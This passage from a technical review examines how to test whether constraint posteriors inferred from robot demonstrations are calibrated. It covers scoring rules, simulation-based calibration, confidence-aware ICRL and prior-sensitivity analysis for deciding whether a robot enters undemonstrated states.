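A posterior that stays at a prior of 0.5 has the worst Brier score, about five times that of the 0.05 forecast. The Brier score is almost the same for forecasts of 0.05 and 0, although a forecast of 0 wrongly rules out any danger. The log score penalises that error much more, so it is better suited to rare but serious prohibitions, but a single forbidden state with a reported probability of 0 makes the whole score infinite.

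The Brier score also separates calibration from usefulness. Let group $k$ contain a share $f_k$ of the states, all with reported probability $\hat p_k$, and let $o_k$ be the share of the group that is forbidden. If $\bar o$ is the share forbidden overall, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k f_k(\hat p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k f_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar o(1-\bar o) .$$

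For the forecast of 0.5, the three terms are 0.2025, 0 and 0.0475. For the forecast of 0.05, they are 0, 0 and 0.0475. The second forecast is perfectly calibrated, but a robot cannot use it to choose between remote states because it is the same for all of them. A learner that correctly assigned 0.01 to half the states and 0.09 to the rest would also be calibrated, and would have a slightly better score of 0.0459. A learner that assigned 1 to every constrained state and 0 to every other state would score 0.

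### Three sources of miscalibration

A poor score can come from computing the posterior incorrectly. The sampler that got stuck at one doorway gave a probability of 1 for cells whose exact posterior probability was 0.55, an error that a better sampler would fix.

The demonstrator model can also be wrong. When five recordings of one commuter reflected a single old decision, the program computed a posterior probability of 0.99 that A was forbidden, but the correct value was 0.73. Across many such commuters, A would be forbidden in only 73% of the cases where the program reported 0.99, even if it computed every posterior exactly.

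Finally, the prior can be wrong, as when the constraint probability of remote states stays at 0.5 but 5% of them are forbidden. Neither a better sampler nor more demonstrations of the same task would help. Each error needs a different remedy, so a tester should change one part of the test at a time. The first step is to check the computation under the model's own assumptions. The tester can then replace the simulated demonstrator, and after that the source of the true constraints.

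### Simulation-based calibration

Checking a program against one known truth can be misleading. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, consider an unknown quantity with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, which someone measures with an error of variance 1. If the true value is 0 and the measurement happens to be 2.1, the correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the truth is about 1.5 standard deviations away. A faulty program that uses 10 for both variances gets a standard deviation of 2.2 and seems to recover the truth better. (The paper prints the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, but its argument still holds.)

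Talts and colleagues instead test a program on many truths drawn from the prior. For constraints, their procedure would work as follows:

1. Draw a constraint $\tilde z$ from the prior, along with the penalty weight and $\beta$ if they are unknown.
2. Simulate demonstrations from the demonstrator model under $\tilde z$.
3. Run the inference program on them and keep $L$ roughly independent posterior samples.
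4. Choose a quantity that depends on the constraint, such as the number of forbidden cells in one corner of the map. Count how many samples have a lower value than $\tilde z$. This count is the rank, between 0 and $L$.
5. Repeat with new constraints and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, the histogram is flat apart from chance. The reason is that

$$p(\tilde z)\,p(\mathcal D\mid\tilde z) = p(\mathcal D)\,p(\tilde z\mid\mathcal D),$$

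so for any given demonstrations, the true constraint is itself a draw from the posterior. It is therefore equally likely to take any position among the $L$ samples.

The shape of the histogram helps diagnose errors. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the samples too often and the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks bunch in the middle. If the samples are too low on average, the ranks pile up at the high end. Successive samples from a Metropolis–Hastings chain are correlated, which also produces spikes at the ends, so Talts and colleagues recommend thinning the chain first.

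A forbidden-state indicator takes only two values, so the true value ties with many of the samples. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) breaks these ties by choosing the rank at random among the tied positions. Suppose 20 of 99 samples forbid a state. If the state is truly forbidden, 79 samples are lower and 20 are tied, so the rank is chosen at random from 79 to 99. If the state is allowed, no samples are lower and 79 are tied, so the rank is chosen from 0 to 79.

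The method works for any program that can produce posterior samples, including variational ones. Talts and colleagues tested a general-purpose variational method on a simple linear regression, using 10,000 simulated datasets and 100 posterior samples for each. Its posteriors consistently underestimated the slope by a wide margin. Because a variational method can fail even on a simple regression, variational posteriors over constraints need the same test.

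The main drawback is the time it takes to repeat the inference. The 81-cell sampling run from earlier took about a tenth of a second, so 1,000 repetitions would take under two minutes. The run on a 100-by-100 grid took four and a half hours, so 1,000 repetitions would take about 188 days on one computer. The repetitions are independent, so they can run in parallel on many computers, and even a few simulations can reveal large errors.

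### A program that returns the prior

A program that ignores the demonstrations and samples from the prior will pass the test. The true constraint and the samples then come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform.

Modrák and colleagues show that ranking a quantity that also depends on the data can detect a method that simply returns the prior, and they recommend using the likelihood. In the three-route example with a hard constraint and a prior of 0.5, every simulated demonstration enters some cell that about half the prior's samples forbid. Those samples give the demonstration a likelihood of zero, while the true constraint always gives it a positive likelihood. The true constraint's likelihood would therefore rank above about half the samples every time, leaving the lower half of the rank histogram almost empty.

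This doesn't solve the problem of cell D, which lies on no route. The exact posterior for D equals the prior, so a correct program should return the prior. Simulation-based calibration draws the true constraint from the same prior, so D is forbidden in half of the simulated worlds, and a reported probability of 0.5 is calibrated across those worlds. If only 5% of such cells are forbidden in real buildings, the test can't detect the mismatch. Talts and colleagues state that this kind of calibration is "limited exclusively to the computational aspect" of an analysis.

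Constraints drawn from the prior can also be very different from the actual problem. With a uniform prior over sets of cells, three quarters of the draws forbid the start or the goal. In the doorway example, where each cell had a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden, a test with 1,000 repetitions would include only about two draws that close a doorway completely, like the case that trapped the sampler.

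Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, test the inference near the observed data. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) lists the steps. For constraints, the tester would draw a constraint from the posterior given the real demonstrations and simulate further demonstrations under that constraint. The program would then infer a new posterior from both sets of demonstrations, and the tester would rank the drawn constraint among samples from the new posterior.

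In the doorway example, every repetition would now involve a closed doorway. If different runs settle on different doorways, the disagreement shows up in the ranks, but if they all settle on the same one, the program still passes because the constraints the tester draws contain the same error.

### Changing the demonstrator and the constraints

To test the demonstrator model, one can simulate demonstrations from a model other than the one the learner assumes. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) does this for regression by generating data from one model, fitting another and measuring how far the rank histogram departs from flat. For constraint inference, one could simulate commuters who follow old habits, or drivers who stay well below the speed limit, while the learner still assumes a maximum-entropy demonstrator.

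Real demonstrators may differ from any simulated one. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) studies inference when the simulator doesn't match the real data. It uses calibration pairs, which are observations with known true parameters. With 1,000 pairs on a simple Gaussian problem, the ranks were close to uniform for every method except those trained only on simulations. With 1,000 pairs of wind tunnel data, the ranks were clearly not uniform for any method.

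For constraints, a calibration pair would be an environment with known rules and recordings of people moving through it. Such pairs could help correct the reported probabilities as well as test them. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) tries to produce roughly calibrated intervals. A similar correction for state probabilities could change 0.5 to 0.05 for states far from the demonstrated paths. But if states beside those paths also have a reported probability of 0.5, and half of them are forbidden, a single correction fitted to both groups would be wrong for each.

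### Demonstrated, adjacent and remote states

An average over all states can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose a method gives each of 200 states a 0.5 probability of being forbidden. Of the 100 states near the demonstrations, 95 are forbidden, and of the 100 remote states, 5 are. Half of the 200 states are forbidden, so the point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, although 0.5 is far from the fraction forbidden in either group.

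If the model and the prior are right, an exact posterior is the correct probability given the demonstrations, so it is calibrated in any group that the tester defines from the demonstrations alone. If the posterior is clearly miscalibrated in one region over many environments, something is wrong with the method.

This doesn't apply to groups defined by the hidden truth. For example, among states that are truly forbidden, the fraction forbidden is always 100%, whatever probabilities the method reported. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), which covers experiments to find which of many factors matter, reports interval coverage separately for factors with and without an effect. Coverage was lower for the factors that the method had missed. This breakdown helps locate errors, but even an exact posterior can have low coverage in a group defined by the truth.

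A test by region could go as follows:

1. Collect many environments with known constraints that don't come from the learner's prior, such as buildings with mapped restricted areas. Set some of them aside for tuning.
2. Record or simulate demonstrations in the others and run the inference without revealing the constraints.
3. Label each state as demonstrated if it appears in a demonstration, adjacent if it is within, say, two moves of one that does, and remote otherwise. Choose the distance before looking at any results.
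4. For each region, plot a reliability diagram and calculate both scores. Compare them with a constant forecast equal to the forbidden share of that region in the tuning environments.
5. Estimate the error of each score by resampling whole environments, not single states.

In a hypothetical result averaged over environments with 1,000 states each, the method assigns a constraint probability of 0.8 to half the states in the adjacent region and 0 to the rest, and both values are correct. In the remote region, it assigns 0.5 to every state. The constant forecasts are correct for each region.

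| Region | States | Share forbidden | Brier score, method | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 700 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Adjacent | 100 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Remote | 200 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| All | 1,000 | 5% | 0.058 | 0.034 |

The overall score of 0.058 looks small because most of the states are easy. The method is very informative about the adjacent states, but in the remote region a user would do far better using the average from other buildings instead.

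Distance from the demonstrated path is only a rough guide to how much evidence there is about a state. In the three-route example, cell A could be far from the route through B, yet avoiding it was strong evidence of a constraint. A tester should therefore also group states by $m$, the probability that a reward-seeking demonstrator would enter the state if nothing were forbidden. This separates A from D even if both are equally far from the demonstrated path.

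A complete test would also score trajectories in each region. Those that cross several remote cells are the most informative, because they show whether the method correctly represents the dependence between those cells.

### What published evaluations measure

The main benchmark, by Liu and colleagues, and the 2024 UAICRL experiments both report violation rates and the reward earned before a violation. These metrics measure the policy but don't test whether the probabilities are calibrated. In the three-route example, changing the prior from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the constraint probability from 0.81 to 0.31 for cell C and from 0.50 to 0.10 for cell D. A planner that avoids cells with a probability above 0.5 takes route B in both cases, so the two posteriors lead to the same violation rate and reward.

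Measures of how well a method ranks forbidden states above allowed ones don't test calibration, because halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. Success at choosing new demonstrations doesn't test it either. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses them using samples from its posterior, which can work well as long as the uncertainty is greatest in the right places, even if the amount of uncertainty is wrong.

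Some outputs look like probabilities but were never meant to be calibrated. For example, the network of Anwar and colleagues outputs numbers between 0 and 1, but these depend partly on the adjustable strength of a training term that favours "allowed".

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether the probabilities in a constraint posterior are calibrated. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues could partly support such a test, because they added known constraints to each environment and generated the demonstrations themselves. They don't guarantee that these demonstrations are optimal, so a test would also measure how well the learner performs with an imperfect demonstrator. But each simulated robot has one fixed boundary, so thousands of states on one side of it amount to a single observation. A tester would have to move the boundary at random between runs.

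### Evidence from reward posteriors

The closest direct evidence comes from Bajgar and colleagues' August 2026 tests on random grids. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward almost exactly 90% of the time, while AVRIL's contained it only 52% of the time. But the researchers drew the true rewards from the same normal distribution they used as the prior, with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, so a program that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have reached about 90%.

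Bajgar and colleagues note that AVRIL reverts to the prior if one of its settings is too low. A setting that low would have raised its coverage from 52% to about 90%, even though it would have learned nothing. They instead chose the setting that brought AVRIL closest to the reference posterior, which is a more sensible goal.

Each posterior's log density at the true reward is more informative than its coverage. It averaged −2.43 per state for the reference sampler ValueWalk, −2.44 for QVIRL and −7.57 for AVRIL. The prior alone would average about −2.52. For ValueWalk and QVIRL, the demonstrations therefore raised the density at the true reward by an average of only 8% or 9% per state, which is plausible because they reached at most 25 of the 64 states. The scores are good evidence that QVIRL computes its posterior accurately, but they provide little evidence of how it would do with a wrong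 prior.

The coverage figure also pools all the states. If 25 states were demonstrated, an overall figure of 90% could come from 82% coverage in those and 95% in the other 39. The design of the grids can create such differences. Bajgar and colleagues made each state terminal, meaning that a run ends there, with probability 0.1, and then made the 10% of states with the highest rewards terminal too. The learner knows which states are terminal but uses the same prior for every state's reward. The prior's 90% interval would contain the true reward in only about 71% of the terminal states, but in 94% of the others. The demonstrations may correct some of this imbalance, and reporting coverage by region would show how much.

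In an appendix, Bajgar and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong demonstrator model by training QVIRL with four assumed values of $\beta$ on experts generated with each of those values, using 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less rational expert than the real one, and in general a slight underestimate of $\beta$ did less harm than an overestimate. They measured the probability QVIRL gave to the best action, not interval coverage, so the effect of a wrong $\beta$ on calibration remains unknown.

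In the 2024 ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues scored predictions of the expert's actions on 100 held-out trajectories. With little data on a simulated lunar lander, AVRIL's average log probability for the expert's actions was about −10, equivalent to a probability of about 0.00005, even though there were four possible actions. The log score clearly showed that AVRIL was overconfident there. But predicting actions tests a posterior only where the expert goes. In the three-route example, the predictions are the same whether the probability that cell D is constrained is 0.1 or 0.9.

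### Dropout and ensembles away from the data

The remaining evidence comes from other tasks and bears only indirectly on dropout and ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) studies models that learn human preferences to train other models. It proves that its prediction intervals reach approximately the stated coverage for nearly all inputs as the calibration data grow. The proof assumes that the calibration and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. This assumption fails for a remote part of a building if the calibration examples come only from places where inspectors have checked the rules.

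The wind-tunnel results above are also a reason for caution, because those methods remained miscalibrated even with 1,000 real examples. But neither result shows how dropout or ensembles behave far from their training data. A tester could check this for constraint networks by running the regional test on dropout and ensembles and seeing whether either beats the constant forecast in the remote region.

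## Deciding whether to enter an undemonstrated state

The posterior probability that cell C is forbidden is 0.81 with a prior of 0.5 per cell and 0.31 with a prior of 0.1. Whether that difference matters depends on what a robot would gain or lose by entering. Let $p$ be the posterior probability that a state is forbidden, $G$ the gain from entering compared with the best alternative, and $L$ the loss from a violation. Entering is worth $G - pL$ on average, so the robot should enter if

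$$pL < G, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < G/L .$$

If the loss from a violation is ten times the gain, the threshold is 0.1 and the robot should stay out of C under either prior. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is 0.5, so the robot should stay out with the 0.5 prior and enter with the 0.1 prior. The posterior only has to be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

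An absolute rule against violating constraints assigns an infinite loss to any violation, so the robot would avoid every state with any chance of being forbidden. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* argues that this makes planning impossible in most realistic settings, such as a robot arm in a cluttered home. Its planner instead accepts a path if the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit, so the user doesn't need to assign a loss to violations.

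### Small probabilities

The worse a violation would be, the smaller the probabilities that can change the decision. If the loss is 1,000 times the gain $G$, the robot has to distinguish a 0.0005 probability of violation from a 0.005 probability. If the posterior probability is 0.0005 but the correct one is 0.005, the robot expects to gain half of $G$ per entry but loses four times $G$ on average.

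Such small probabilities are also the hardest to check. If a fraction $p$ of states is forbidden, the chance of finding no forbidden state among $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the fraction is below 0.1, a tester must check 29 states and find none forbidden. For 0.01 the number is 299, and for 0.001 it is 2,995. States in the same building are rarely independent, so reaching the last figure could require testing in thousands of buildings.

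Errors in the estimated probabilities do more harm when a robot uses those probabilities to choose which states to enter. Suppose 1% of remote states are forbidden, and a method assigns a 0.001 probability of being forbidden to a random half of them and 0.019 to the rest. These probabilities are right on average. But a robot that enters only states rated below 0.005 will enter only those rated 0.001, and 1% of those are forbidden, ten times the estimated rate.

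Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in a simulation in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and a reward above a certain level counted as harm and ended the run. One safeguard estimated each action's probability of harm using the most pessimistic theory among those with enough posterior probability. When the safeguard was limited to a few theories, it still overestimated this probability for most actions, but usually underestimated it for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

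### From one state to a whole path

A path usually crosses several undemonstrated states. If $p_s$ is the probability that state $s$ is forbidden, the probability that the path violates the constraint satisfies

$$\max_s\, p_s \;\le\; P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \sum_s p_s .$$

If a path passes through 20 states, each with a 0.01 probability of being forbidden, the probability that at least one is forbidden is between 0.01 and 0.20. It is 0.01 if the states are all forbidden or all allowed together, $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$ if they are independent, and 0.20 if at most one can be forbidden. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot should take the path only in the first case, but a planner that checked each state separately would take it in all three.

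The dependence between states doesn't matter if every forbidden state on the path adds the same penalty. The expected number of violations is 0.2 in each case, so the single-state probabilities are enough. The joint probabilities are needed if the constraint is hard or if violations after the first add no further damage, which is also why planning on the mean constraint fails.

Even correct probabilities for single steps can be misleading. Bengio and colleagues included a safeguard that used the true probability of harm and blocked any action for which it exceeded 0.1. Harm was still frequent over runs of up to 25 steps. If every step carried a risk of 0.1, the risk over a 25-step run would be $1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93$.

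The planner in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* uses its belief over constraints to calculate the probability that a whole path is safe. In the quadrotor experiment, the first plan was safe under 69.1% of the possible constraints. Combined with the figures for the backup plans, this gives a prediction of no violations in 69% of runs, one violation in 17% and two in 8%. The frequencies in 500,000 simulated runs closely matched these predictions. The match confirms only that the probabilities were calculated correctly, because the true constraints again came from the planner's own belief.

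### Confidence-aware constraint inference

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues introduced confidence-aware ICRL (CA-ICRL) in 2024 in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The user supplies demonstrations and a confidence level $\lambda$, such as 90%. According to the paper, the method returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability $\lambda$ or more. If the constraint is a minimum gap between cars, the inferred gap should be at least as long as the true minimum. (The paper's impact statement has this the wrong way round, with the true minimum at least as long as the inferred one.)

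The method uses a low quantile $\phi^*(\tau)$ of its Beta distribution over the feasibility $\phi(\tau)$ of each trajectory $\tau$, defined by

$$P\big(\phi(\tau) \ge \phi^*(\tau)\big) = \lambda .$$

A neural network compares $\tau$ with each expert trajectory. Each comparison yields two numbers between 0 and 1, one counting as a fraction of an observation that $\tau$ is feasible and the other as a fraction of an observation that it is infeasible. The Beta distribution's parameters are 1 plus the sum of the feasible fractions and 1 plus the sum of the infeasible fractions. If five expert trajectories each contribute a full observation of feasibility and none of infeasibility, the distribution is Beta(6, 1), and $\phi^*$ at 90% confidence is 0.68. With 100 such trajectories, $\phi^*$ is 0.98. If no expert trajectory contributes anything, the distribution is Beta(1, 1) and $\phi^*$ is 0.10.

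These counts would make the method strict about unfamiliar trajectories and less strict as evidence accumulates, but only if the network assigns almost no evidence to trajectories unlike the expert's. The training does not require it to do so.

As in VICRL, training alternates between a policy step and a constraint step. The constraint step updates the network to maximise

$$\prod_{\tau \in \mathcal D} \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\phi^*(\tau)}{Z(\phi^*)} .$$

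This is the maximum-entropy likelihood with the quantile in place of the feasibility.

CA-ICRL also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a minimum reward for the policy. If the policy earns less, the user collects more demonstrations and runs the inference again, because more evidence should permit a looser constraint and therefore more reward. On the simulated walker at 80% confidence, Subramanian and colleagues raised the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000, and the number of demonstrations needed rose with it.

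A constraint that is too loose can also produce a high reward, and the test can't detect this. A user who keeps adding demonstrations and stops at the first success is more likely to end up with such a constraint. More demonstrations won't help if the only way to earn the required reward is through a state like D, about which this task provides no evidence.

Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on the benchmark's five simulated robots and two driving tasks, with 50 random seeds. At 70% confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30% on every robot except the pendulum. CA-ICRL generally had fewer violations and earned more reward than VICRL and three other baselines, and most differences were statistically significant. At 80% confidence on the walker, violations fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations.

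Another test on the walker used 150 demonstrations and confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Higher confidence led to fewer violations and less reward. The method is slow because it compares every policy trajectory with every expert trajectory. The robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two graphics processors.

### Whether 90% confidence is right 90% of the time

The training objective does not ensure that the stated confidence is correct. It depends on $\lambda$ only through $\phi^*$, and a suitable Beta distribution can produce any $\phi^*$ between 0 and 1 at any confidence level. For example, $\phi^*$ is 0.8 for Beta(10.3, 1) at 90% confidence and for Beta(3.1, 1) at 50%, so both give the same likelihood and the same policy. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore learn the same constraint at every confidence level and output a more favourable Beta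 distribution when the user asks for more confidence.

The confidence level did affect behaviour in the experiments. The network's limits, its starting weights or incomplete training may explain this, but none of them would make 90% the right figure. The objective also has no prior term, so the Beta distribution isn't a posterior derived from Bayes' rule.

Even if the Beta distribution were correct for every trajectory, the quantile would give 90% confidence for each trajectory separately, not for the whole constraint. A constraint is at least as strict as the true one only if $\phi^*$ is low enough for all trajectories at once. For 20 independent trajectories, the probability of that is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

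Under a hard constraint, a forbidden trajectory has a true feasibility of 0, so $\phi^*$ is never strict enough for it unless the user sets a cut-off below which a trajectory counts as forbidden.

Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as confirming 70% confidence, but the violation rate is the share of runs that break the rule, while the confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough. Suppose 100 repetitions of the inference all place the boundary a metre too far out, and each resulting policy crosses the true boundary in 10% of its runs. The violation rate is 10%, but none of the 100 constraints is strict enough. The violation rate also doesn't test the constraint in states that the policy wouldn't enter even if they were allowed.

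An appendix to the paper reports a calibration test, so the earlier statement that no one appears to have published one was too strong. The test used 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories for each robot and compared the network's reported probabilities with the true labels in five bins. CA-ICRL had a lower calibration error than VICRL on four robots and a similar one on the pendulum.

This is useful evidence of how the two methods compare, but it doesn't establish the confidence claim. If the reported probability is the cautious quantile, it should be lower than the observed frequency, so close agreement would mean the method wasn't cautious enough. The result also depends on the equal mix of feasible and infeasible trajectories. Suppose 90 of the 100 trajectories with a reported feasibility of 0.9 are feasible, so the method looks perfectly calibrated. If infeasible trajectories were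 nine times as common relative to feasible ones, only half the trajectories in that group would be feasible.

The test includes undemonstrated states, because the demonstrations contained no violations and the infeasible trajectories had to cross the boundary. But it combines them with all the other states, and each robot has only one true boundary. The test gives no separate result for permitted states that the expert never visited.

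Conformal prediction guarantees a stated frequency, but only if the calibration examples resemble the later cases. It scores each calibration example by how poorly the prediction fits it, then sets a threshold from those scores. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this method to decide when a robot should switch to a backup controller before it spills a bottle. Its calibration set consists of trajectories that ended in a spill, but constraint inference usually has no such examples of violations.

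### The case for acting on the posterior

The main argument for using the posterior is that the robot must choose whether to enter or stay out, and staying out can lead to a worse path. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* simulated a quadrotor flying through a maze with five partly known obstacles. A planner that avoided every possibly forbidden state had a cost of 6.29, compared with an average of 1.28 for one that used its belief about the constraints. A planner that assumed unknown space was free averaged 5.51, because it explored a probable dead end.

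These results support acting on the posterior when the robot can detect a danger before it causes harm. The quadrotor could sense obstacles up to two metres away, and the planner required it to be able to brake in time, so a wrong guess usually meant a detour. The true constraints also came from the belief the planner used. A legal prohibition may come with no warning at its boundary, in which case a wrong guess would violate it.

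A robot that must decide whether to enter an undemonstrated state usually has options besides entering or staying out. It can often ask someone, send a sensor ahead, or take a safe route while it waits for an answer.

Another argument for explicit probabilities is that they expose the assumptions behind a decision. Anyone who stays out of D when the harm from a violation is ten times the gain acts as if the probability that D is forbidden were above 0.1. The algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* combines expected reward and an assessment of safety in one value for each action. It also trades one off against the other, but a user can't read the probability of a violation from that value.

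This argument works well for a method with a stated prior, such as 0.1 per cell, but poorly for a neural network whose probabilities far from the data depend on its architecture and starting weights. A user can learn very little from a reported value of 0.1 without also knowing how much of it came from the demonstrations.

### The case against

If a state like D has an independent prior, the demonstrations provide no evidence about it, so its posterior probability only restates the prior, as critics can point out. The demonstrations do provide evidence about A, which the demonstrator gave up reward to avoid, and about D if the prior links it to A.

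Even for D, the number can still be useful to the robot. If 5% of comparable areas in many mapped buildings are forbidden, 0.05 is a reasonable basis for a decision about a similar area, whereas a default of 0.5 chosen for convenience is not. The objection is therefore decisive against arbitrary priors but much weaker against priors drawn from relevant data. It is stronger again when the potential loss is severe, because few analysts will have the thousands of independent cases needed to support a probability below 0.001.

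Relying on the most pessimistic plausible theory still leaves the decision dependent on the prior. Bengio and colleagues' safeguard ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all the more probable ones. For hard constraints, each theory is a set of forbidden states, and the safeguard blocks a state if any of the sets it keeps contains that state.

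In the three-route example with a prior of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the remaining sets are {A} and {A, C}, so the safeguard blocks A and C but allows D. With $\alpha = 0.05$, {A, D} also remains, so the safeguard blocks D too.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. On a map with 100 irrelevant cells and a prior of 0.1 per cell, no set has a prior probability above 0.00003. For $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ would have to be at most about one in a million. The safeguard would then block all 100 cells, so the guarantee would hold only because the robot never enters any of them.

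### How far the prior can change the decision

Prior-sensitivity analysis asks which priors would lead to the same decision. The analyst chooses a range of plausible priors before computing the posterior, then finds where in that range the decision changes. For an independent prior $q$ per cell and five trips through B, entering is the better choice only if $q$ is below these values:

| Loss relative to gain | Threshold for $p$ | Cell A | Cell C | Cell D |
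|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

If the plausible range for $q$ is 0.1 to 0.5, the posterior probability that C is constrained ranges from 0.31 to 0.81. When the loss from a violation is twice the gain from entering, the decision changes at $q = 0.20$, and the analyst should report that the demonstrations aren't enough to decide whether to enter C. When the loss is ten times the gain, the robot should stay out of C for every prior in the range, so the spread in the posterior doesn't matter. The robot should stay out of A in both cases.

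The option to ask can make the decision much less sensitive to the prior. Suppose the gain from entering C is 1, the loss is 2, and asking whether C is allowed costs 0.1 and always gives the right answer:

| Prior $q$ | Probability that C is forbidden | Value of entering | Value of staying out | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.61 | 0 | 0.09 |

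If the robot can't ask, whether it should enter depends on which of the two priors it uses. If it can, asking is the best choice under both priors, and for any $q$ between about 0.03 and 0.68.

The analyst can test many priors without rerunning the sampler by reweighting the existing samples. For example, changing $q$ from 0.5 to 0.1 divides a set's weight by nine for every forbidden cell it contains. Reweighting works for small changes but becomes unreliable on a large map, where a few samples may carry almost all the weight.

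Varying $q$ alone can also make a decision look more secure than it is. In the wet-floor example, the posterior probability for D was 0.65 or 0.03, depending on whether the prior linked D to A or to B. With a threshold of 0.5, the two links lead to opposite decisions. The analysis should therefore also vary the links between states. For states like C, whose probability depends on how carefully the demonstrator pursued reward, it should vary $\beta$ as well.
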